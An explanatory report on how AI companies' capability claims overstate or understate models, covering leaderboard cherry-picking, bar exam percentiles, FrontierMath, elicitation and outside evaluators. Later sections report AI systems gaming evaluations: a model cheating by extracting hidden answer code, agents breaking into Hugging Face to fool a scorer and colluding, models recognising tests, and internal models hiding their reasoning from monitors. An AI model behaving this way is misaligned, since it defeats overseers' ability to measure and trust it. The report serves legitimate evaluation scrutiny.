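A company can report a higher score without improving its model by running many tests and publishing only the best result. Suppose it tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard error of 10 points. A single version has about a 2.3% chance of scoring at least 20 points too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977^27, or nearly half. On average, the best of the 27 scores about 20 points above its true level, so readers who see only that score will overestimate the model by about that much.

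The gain depends on the standard error and grows slowly with the number of versions. With the same standard error of 10 points, picking the better of two versions adds about 6 points, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 50 about 22.

This example resembles a real dispute about LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and a model with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53% of their direct comparisons. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena let companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its release of Llama 4 in April 2025, according to the paper.

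To see how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error overlapped. The margins did overlap, since each was about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10 points. But a company allowed to choose between two equally good copies can still publish the higher score, so the overlap doesn't answer the complaint.

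The size of the effect is harder to establish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports a simulation, but one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and another gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes (a standard error of about 5 points). It added that the gain fades after release as people cast new votes. That is correct for the part of the gain that comes from luck, although a launch-day headline may spread before the new votes arrive.

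Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena, which was defending its own product, said that any developer could test as many versions as LMArena had capacity for. It also promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

With Llama 4, the difference between the tested model and the released one was probably a bigger problem than luck. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) praised Llama 4 Maverick's performance relative to its cost, citing a score of 1,417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that this version had ranked second, while the version developers could download ranked 32nd a week after launch.

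LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental model to appeal to human voters. The published votes showed that this model tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth. The score measured what voters liked, including presentation. LMArena also changed its leaderboard policies, according to the statement reproduced by Willison (2025).

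Meta's words "experimental chat version" were accurate, but few readers would have guessed from them that the model was unavailable. Meta denied training its models on the test questions, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company later admitted using specialized, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder. LeCun was criticizing Meta's management more broadly at the time, but his account is consistent with Meta's reported admission. Llama 4 is no longer Meta's latest model, since the company released Muse Spark in April 2026.

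Outsiders can't see a company's private tests, but they can compare its claims with the results it publishes. OpenAI called Astra the world's most intelligent model, but its launch table showed Astra scoring 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Readers can also check whether the company has dropped a benchmark it reported at its previous launch. It may have a good reason, such as faults in the benchmark, but it should give that reason. In the invented example, the company left out the 62% result it sent to its regulator.

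### Comparisons with people

When a company compares its model with people, the result depends on which people it chose. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) gives GPT-4's score as 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the test that many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI said this put GPT-4 in the top 10% of test takers but did not say where the percentile came from.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, traced a likely source to score charts from Illinois. A score of 300 was at about the 90th percentile in February 2019. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score much lower than people taking it for the first time. Martínez kept GPT-4's score the same and changed only the comparison group:

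| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | GPT-4's percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| July test takers | 68th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 45th or 48th | 15th |

GPT-4's percentile among those who passed is 48th in the paper's abstract and 45th in its table. All the percentiles are estimates. The July figures come from an Illinois exam slightly different from the Uniform Bar Exam, and the others assume that scores follow a normal distribution. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice half of the exam but questioned how the graders had marked the essays. If the graders were too generous, the true percentiles would be even lower.

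GPT-4 still passed, and OpenAI estimated that its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the 10th percentile, so the improvement was real. The overstatement was in "top 10%", which most people would take to mean better than nine in ten would-be lawyers. Even a correct percentile would have been weak evidence of skill as a lawyer, because lawyers' daily work isn't answering multiple-choice questions. A model has also absorbed a great deal of legal text in training, whereas human candidates sit the exam without books.

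The result is now old, and better comparisons exist. *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) describes an experiment in which law professors gave their final exams to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and graded it on the same curve as their students. Its grades ranged from B+ to A+, which the professors called good but "far short of superhuman". A year earlier, OpenAI's o3 had received grades from B to A+. This comparison is much more informative because the students and the model answered the same questions, although it covers only a few courses and one set of students.

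Companies still use bar exam questions in their marketing. LawSites (2026) reported that the legal technology company Descrybe tested its new product against ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 200 multiple-choice questions from the exam. Descrybe also assessed the reasoning behind each answer, which is better than only counting correct choices. But it ran the test itself and published the results on the day it launched the product, so someone outside the company needs to repeat the comparison.

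The invented company's claim that its model matches expert engineers fails at this step because nobody gave the engineers the tasks. They might have solved 95% of them, well above even the model's 80% figure, or only 50%, below its 62% figure. A proper comparison would also test the model and the engineers under similar conditions. An engineer normally submits one solution, so the company would need to use the model's 62% figure. It would also have to say how long the engineers had and whether they already knew the code.

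ARC-AGI-3 offers a proper human comparison, because ARC Prize had people play the games and counted their actions. It reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This supports a claim that Astra solves these games more efficiently than most people, but not a claim about people's jobs.

### Repeats by outsiders

The best evidence for a capability statement is often a repeat of the test by someone with no financial stake in the result. Repeats are hard to interpret when the results differ, as they did for OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath. In December 2024, OpenAI said o3 could solve more than 25% of the problems. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%, as Dataconomy (2025) reported.

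Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10%. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, which would give its score a margin of error of about 6 points. Epoch used 290 problems, so its margin is about 3.5 points. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used better supporting software or more computing time. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said that the 25% came from "aggressive" computing settings, and the company's published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

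ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model, adapted for chat and other products. According to the report republished by BusinessGhana, every version of o3 on sale used less computing than the one ARC Prize had tested. OpenAI's 25% may therefore have been accurate for a model and an amount of computing that customers never had, but it became an overstatement when people took it as a guide to the product.

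Epoch found a similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares Epoch's figure of 11% with OpenAI's 32%, which OpenAI got by letting the model use a programming tool. Epoch gave several possible reasons for the gap but said it didn't know all the details of OpenAI's methods. Without those details, an outside tester can't tell whether the company's claim was wrong or the two tests were different.

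OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath raised another suspicion, that it had trained its models on the benchmark's answers. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not been clear enough about its relationship with OpenAI, which had commissioned and paid for the problems. OpenAI could see most of the answers. If OpenAI had trained on them, its models should do better on those problems than on the ones whose answers Epoch withheld.

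Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports such a comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. On the easier three tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose answers OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but Epoch withheld only 53 answers from the easier tiers and 20 problems from Tier 4, so the comparison could easily miss a small advantage from OpenAI's access.

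The o3 scores are now out of date. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) says that Epoch found errors in 42% of the original problems and released a corrected set in June 2026. Every model's score rose, but the rankings changed little. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4. Experts once argued over scores of 10% and 25% on this benchmark, but it can now barely distinguish the best models.

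A tester who fails to reproduce a company's result may have made a mistake, so the failure alone doesn't prove that the company lied or was wrong. Artificial Analysis first gave Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than Maverick, 36 points on its index. It then found that it had been rejecting answers written as "The best answer is A". The Decoder reported that Scout's score rose to 43 once those answers were accepted. Meta also blamed early problems with the services running the model, which would have lowered outsiders' scores without changing what the model could do.

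Outside evaluators can also report better results for a model than its developer did. OpenAI's launch table showed Astra 4.5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the two were tied. A new version of the index or different model settings could explain the change, so readers should check the version and settings before deciding that either company is ahead.

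Readers should check that the tester used the same model, tasks, tools and number of attempts before treating a lower score as a refutation. If the invented model's tasks divide into the three groups described earlier, a second run with one attempt at each of the same 500 tasks should come within about 3 points of the first, because only chance differs between the runs. A tester who got 50% would have good reason to ask the company what was different. One who got 62% would have confirmed the figure the company sent to its regulator. The company could truthfully say that this result didn't contradict its 80%, which came from eight attempts, but it should still tell customers how many attempts it used.

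## Testing a statement for understatement

An outsider who confirms the invented company's 62% still doesn't know whether the model could do better. Understatement is harder to prove than overstatement because, although one success proves that a model can do a task, a failure shows only that it did not succeed with those prompts, those tools and that much time.

Even ten failures in a row are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model with a 5% chance of success on each try would still fail all ten about 60% of the time, but someone who tried 100 times would almost certainly get at least one success. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten straight failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%.

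Outsiders can still look for signs of understatement. They can compare the company's test with how people use the model, ask what result would have changed the company's conclusion, and find out what results others later got from the same model. They can also compare what the company told different audiences, and compare its public models with those it keeps internal.

### Weak elicitation

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic justified claims that their models were not too dangerous. Stein-Perlman argued that the companies' tests brought out too little of what the models could do, and that their reports rarely explained why the results meant the models were safe.

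The clearest case of weak elicitation came from Meta. Language models scored poorly on its cybersecurity tests, and the company concluded that they were unlikely to greatly change hacking or defence against it. Other researchers then let a model reason step by step and use tools, as a real attacker would, and its score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Meta later acknowledged the missing tools as a limitation but kept the same method. Stein-Perlman did not think the models were dangerous, so Meta's conclusion may have been right, but its tests could not support it.

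A comparison with Anthropic's scores is less clear. On part of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.24 and an older version, Sonnet 3.6, at 0.21. METR had already scored the older version at 0.51. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), an earlier post by Stein-Perlman, Anthropic said its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's because of differences in infrastructure, which it aimed to reduce. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic's elicitation was weak but had not investigated how METR calculated its score. Differences in how Anthropic and METR combined their runs could explain some of the gap.

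The number of tries matters most for tasks that a model usually fails. Suppose a model solves a task 15% of the time and each try is independent. The chance that it fails eight times in a row is 0.85^8, or 27%, so it has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. A company could truthfully report either 15% or 73%.

Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because developers would probably have little trouble improving a model that succeeded 10% of the time. But for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it counted a single attempt on SWE-bench Verified. Stein-Perlman thought this was a mistake, but mentioned that a "reasonable" person at Anthropic disagreed.

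### How Google DeepMind's score rose from 0.15 to 0.72

Google DeepMind also used RE-Bench to check whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could automate AI research. A score of 0 on a task matches a poor starting solution given to the model, and a score of 1 matches a good solution written by a person. Stein-Perlman reported that Google DeepMind first scored the model at about 0.15, based on single attempts, and later raised this to about 0.72 by taking several attempts into account.

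Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on May 9, gives the new score as 0.73 and explains that Google recalculated it "using METR's methodology". The model had not improved between the two calculations.

The resemblance to the 15% and 73% in the example above is a coincidence. RE-Bench gives partial credit, so a score of 0.15 does not mean that the model solved 15% of the tasks, and Google DeepMind did not calculate the chance of one success in eight tries. According to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (July 2025), the company gave the model 32 hours for each task, divided into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. It made 64 of the 45-minute runs, repeatedly drew 43 of them at random and recorded the best score in each draw.

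Taking the best score is reasonable when the model or its user can tell which attempt worked best. For example, a researcher trying to speed up a program can time every version and keep the fastest. On one RE-Bench task the model could not see its own score, so Google DeepMind averaged the runs instead. The resulting lower figure was a fair guide to a typical run but a poor one to what someone could achieve with 32 hours of computing, which matters more when a company wants to rule out a dangerous ability.

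### What would have changed the conclusion

After the higher score, Google DeepMind still concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below its "critical capability level" for automating AI research, but it gave a different explanation. In May, it wrote that the model was "still far from matching human performance" on RE-Bench. In July, it reported that the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions, and explained that the model had not reached its alert threshold, an early warning level that the company had set above human performance.

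Google DeepMind had a sensible reason for such a high threshold. RE-Bench tasks are short and need little background knowledge, so the company expected AI to match people on them long before AI could run a research programme. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended Anthropic's high thresholds on similar grounds, arguing that real work demands long-term memory and continual learning that the tests leave out. But Google DeepMind didn't publish its threshold, so outsiders couldn't tell how close the model had come to reaching it. A company that wants others to trust its conclusion should publish the threshold before it runs the test.

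Stein-Perlman found the same gap in reports on biological weapons. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat experts on three of the four tests OpenAI reported, but OpenAI did not say what result would have shown that o3 could give novices this help.

Failing such a test is some evidence that a model is safe, because someone who lacks the knowledge probably can't build the weapon. Passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, since a weapon also takes laboratory skill and materials, but the company then needs other evidence of safety. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it acknowledged that one biology test was so easy that it could no longer rule out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude 4 only that the models were below that test's threshold,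 and did not repeat the warning.

A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which graded seven developers, independently made the same complaint, writing that the reasoning linking a test to a risk was "usually absent".

None of the three companies appears to have replied to Stein-Perlman directly. In August 2025, Google DeepMind answered a different complaint, from British lawmakers about the late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK's AI Security Institute. That answer doesn't cover thresholds or the number of attempts.

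Google DeepMind's July report filled some of the gaps. It disclosed that the model had 10 to 50 attempts at each cybersecurity challenge, with a simple harness, and that one success was enough to pass. On one set of challenges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts and older models had 10 to 30, so some of its apparent improvement may have come from the extra attempts.

The companies' conclusions about biology changed as well. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities (Stein-Perlman, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, 2025). Their case for safety now depended on blocking dangerous answers and preventing theft of the models. A year later, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out a critical level of cybersecurity capability (Axios,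 *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

### A survey that could not show a low risk

As models get better at the tests, companies have to rely on other evidence, which can also understate what they can do. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of autonomy had become too easy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised the survey in detail.

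The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as those who thought it was zero, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" could not have shown that the risk was very low.

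Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and later reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but asking only the people with alarming answers to reconsider can only lower the result. METR also pointed out that the survey asked about abilities "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged modest answers.

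METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Outsiders' experience with a model can therefore support a company's modest claim as well as contradict it. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic veto the review, but Anthropic removed nothing from the review and published no objection to its conclusions.

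### What the company told other audiences

Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described how OpenAI and Anthropic, before their planned stock-market listings, were trying to persuade investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe enough.

Two claims can sound inconsistent and both be true. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products and internal systems, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). If researchers spent 40% of their time writing code and AI cut that time to zero, the other 60% would remain, and research would be only about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6). Anthropic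 put both claims in one document, where readers could compare them. If it had told investors only about the code and officials only about the speed of research, each group would have had a distorted picture.

In the invented example, the 62% that the company reports to its regulator is the right answer if the regulator asked how often the model succeeds on a single attempt. It is misleading if the regulator wanted to know what someone could do with the model over several tries, because the company left out the 80%. Someone breaking into a computer will usually know at once when an attempt works, without a benchmark's hidden tests.

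The omission matters even more if it changes a decision. Suppose the regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve 75% of the tasks. The model would need them at 80% but not at 62%. If the threshold were 90%, the safeguards would not be required at either score, but the regulator would still think the model was much further below the threshold than it was.

The company can't call this an honest error, because it advertised the 80% figure. The advertisement doesn't correct the problem either, because an official who saw it could not tell why the two figures differed. Whatever the law requires it to report, the company should give the regulator both figures, the number of attempts behind each, and any evidence that better tools would raise the figures.

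### Unreleased models

Outsiders can't run any of these checks on a model they have never used. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that both companies had internal models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, said that the models had been hard to contain or control in tests and that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release them.

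OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. In these statements, neither company denied having much stronger models or said how much stronger they were.

The sources were anonymous, and employees who are worried about safety may be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a journalist. But some public evidence supports what they said. The version of Claude behind the Riemann proof was an unreleased research model, and unreleased models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. These events show that the internal models can do remarkable things, but not how large the gap between internal and released models is on ordinary work. The article gives no test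 scores that would show this.

Anthropic had already described an unreleased "Model 2" in its August risk report, saying that employees used it heavily and that it was noticeably better than Claude Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. The improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

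The descriptions "noticeably better" in August and "far more powerful" in November do not necessarily conflict. Anthropic may have trained a stronger model in the meantime, or the November sources may have meant different abilities. Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in its August assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Its description of Model 2 may therefore have been too modest, even if its staff believed it.

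Companies can have good reasons to say little about an unfinished model. Its abilities may change during training, and early scores may be wrong. Publishing details of a new hacking skill could help attackers or make the model a more attractive target for thieves. Companies may also want to keep information from rivals, which is a commercial reason but not a dishonest one.

Silence becomes an understatement when a company encourages people to judge its abilities by its public models. If an executive tells legislators that AI cannot yet do something, and an internal model has done it, the statement is false. "Our released models cannot do it" would be true, but it would still mislead legislators who had asked what to prepare for. A company can avoid this without publishing anything dangerous by saying that it has a stronger model, roughly how much stronger it is and whether staff already use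 it, as Anthropic did for Model 2. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers go further and work with METR to give the public evidence about how much AI is speeding up their own research.

### Models that recognise a test

A company can also understate a model's abilities without knowing it. Tests often look different from ordinary use, and a model that detects the difference may, for instance, give weaker answers to questions that resemble a test for dangerous knowledge. Training could have caused this by rewarding caution on such questions, without anything like a human plan to deceive.

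Suppose a model would solve 60% of a set of tasks in ordinary use, but recognises 40% of them as tests and fails those. If the recognised tasks are as hard as the others, its score will be 0.6 × 60%, or 36%. Running more tasks of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would stay around 36%. Extra attempts at each task wouldn't help either if the model recognised the same tasks each time.

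Staff who saw only the 36% would be making an honest mistake if they reported it as the model's ability. If they have evidence that the model recognises tests but publish the figure without it, they are telling a half-truth. They could instead publish the figure with a warning and check it against the model's performance in everyday work.

In 2025, Google DeepMind could argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro had too little awareness of its situation to cause severe harm by deceiving its overseers. The model failed eight of the company's 11 challenges for this ability on all 50 tries. But Mills' sources said that in late 2026 the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or gave them a false account of it. A low score on a test of situational awareness is also harder to trust as models improve, because a model that understood its situation well might recognise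 that test too.

### Researchers who play down what models can do

Academics and critics also sometimes understate AI's abilities, often while trying to correct a company's exaggerations. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collects examples from research on language processing. In 2017, researchers fooled the best reading-comprehension models by adding text that did not fool people. The best model they studied scored 39 out of 100 on the harder version of their test. By 2019, a newer model scored 69, but papers were still citing the 2017 result as a weakness of "current" systems.

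Bowman also looked at ten papers analysing language models, chosen at random from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, which Google released in 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model called DeBERTa scored 96%. Researchers could have repeated many of their experiments on newer models with little extra work.

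Some tests produce low scores by design. If researchers build a test only from questions that a particular model gets wrong, that model will score zero, however capable it is, and similar models will also do badly. These tests help find weaknesses, but a low score on one does not measure general ability.

The models in these examples are long obsolete, but *Frontier Lag* found in 2026 that the habit of generalising from particular models persists. Bowman worked at New York University when the paper came out and later joined Anthropic. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models would act against its intentions. Readers who suspect a bias towards AI companies can check the 2021 examples themselves.

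Bowman thought hype was probably worst in companies' publicity and the media. He was also concerned that understatement leaves people unprepared for more capable systems and makes accurate warnings less believable. A company may find that an AI system for screening job applicants works well for its purposes. If researchers have told the company's managers that the system understands nothing, the managers may also ignore the researchers' correct warning that it discriminates against some applicants.

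## Independent checks, whistleblowers and corrections

Most people who rely on a company's claims about what its model can do can't test the model themselves. They depend on outsiders who can, or on employees who know what happened inside the company. Neither group has a court's power to demand answers, so their value as a check depends heavily on what access they get and who pays them.

| Who checks | What they can see | Who pays | What the company can withhold or block |
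|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Public and unreleased models, some internal records | Donors; developers supply free computing | Access, and publication of confidential details |
| Epoch AI | Mostly public models and published scores | Donors; some commissioned work | Early access |
| Artificial Analysis | Public models, sometimes before launch | Business customers, including AI companies | Early access |
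| Government institutes | Public models, and unreleased ones by agreement | Taxpayers | Early access, where the agreement is voluntary |
| Transparency scorecards | Public documents, companies' own answers | Universities and donors | Its answers |
| Watchdog groups | Public documents, including old copies | Donors | Very little |
| Journalists | Public documents, interviews, leaks | Readers and advertisers | Interviews and comment |
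| Employees | Internal tests and discussions | The company | Their jobs |

Anyone can test a model that is on sale. Artificial Analysis tests each major release and ranks the models on its index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on that index. Because the lead changes often, a company claiming first place should give the date of the ranking.

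Epoch AI sometimes checks a claim using only published scores. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding software flaws and at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend. This supports Anthropic's claim about writing exploits, but the public evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI has become more independent of developers since OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath. It lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, although a group with one very large donor depends on that donor instead.

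Government testers include the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025, CAISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek for similar performance. Low cost had been a large part of DeepSeek's appeal. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without the company's cooperation because anyone can download them. But CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to win.

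Governments can also withhold information. In *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed today*, Forlini (2026) reported that officials had gone through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies but would not publish it. If officials later announced that a model had passed, outsiders would not know what the evaluation required.

### From access agreement to publication

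Outside evaluators sign a contract before they test an unreleased model. METR signed a standard nondisclosure agreement before it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). OpenAI then gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness. This access reduces the risk that an evaluator will fail to draw out the model's full capabilities. It also gives METR confidential information, which METR sorts into six levels of sensitivity. METR withholds the most sensitive material from some of its own staff, who may therefore be unable to check conclusions based on it (METR, 2026).

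METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if attempts with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

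OpenAI's system card also acknowledged that Sol cheated, so METR's test confirmed that part of the company's account. The trade publication R&D World reported that Sol scored 88.8 on one of OpenAI's benchmarks, against 88.0 for GPT-5.5. Readers could not have told from those precise scores that METR's estimates would differ by a factor of more than 20.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the general trend in AI and partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it was not fully independent of the company's figures.

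OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. They and METR informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

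METR got better terms for a study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies could remove their own confidential information but had no right to approve the final text. But they could withdraw silently before approving any of that information for publication. A fifth company could therefore have taken part and left because of bad results without readers knowing, though nothing suggests that this happened.

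The evaluator's own caution can also weaken a report. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, explaining that its work depends on good relations with them. METR accepts no money from AI companies or from donors who work at the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing from developers. A developer that disliked a report could still refuse METR's next request for access.

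OpenAI kept more control over the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and excluded a later attack on its own systems. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and used about $400,000 of free computing. OpenAI could remove non-public information. The investigators changed the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented, but stood by their conclusions.

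METR's investigation changed OpenAI's account. OpenAI had first said that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents also did things together that none could have done alone, so a test of a single agent can understate what a group can do. The investigators had too many transcripts to read and left much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable", which weakens these findings.

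### Transparency scorecards

A scorecard measures how much companies disclose, not whether the disclosures are true. The best-known example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives each company a score out of 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, has 34 indicators about how a company built its main model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about how people use it. One indicator is whether the company has published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its capability tests.

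The 13 companies in the 2025 edition averaged 41 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Most companies published capability scores, but often without enough detail for anyone to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers usually can't rule out that a model was trained on the answers.

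The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41. Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder and scored four companies for the first time. Those four scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point drop.

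But some companies did become less open. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, and Anthropic was among those that stopped submitting one. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy it used for training, but it didn't in 2025, and harder indicators can't explain that change.

Companies may also be moving their disclosures out of public view. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concern information shared privately. The report draws on a review of more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 developers, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, so the warning does not come from a hostile outsider. In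 the invented example, customers would have seen the problem with the 80% figure at once if the company had published the 62% figure it gave its regulator.

### Employees and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees often know which tests a company ran and did not publish. LeCun's criticism of Meta's Llama 4 results and Mills' report on unreleased models both relied on inside knowledge. But employees who speak out risk losing their salaries and often their shares. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms in May 2024 after the news site Vox reported on them.

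In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on October 2 that an internal investigation had found they mishandled sensitive information. Some of it may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, OpenAI said publicly that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not give details.

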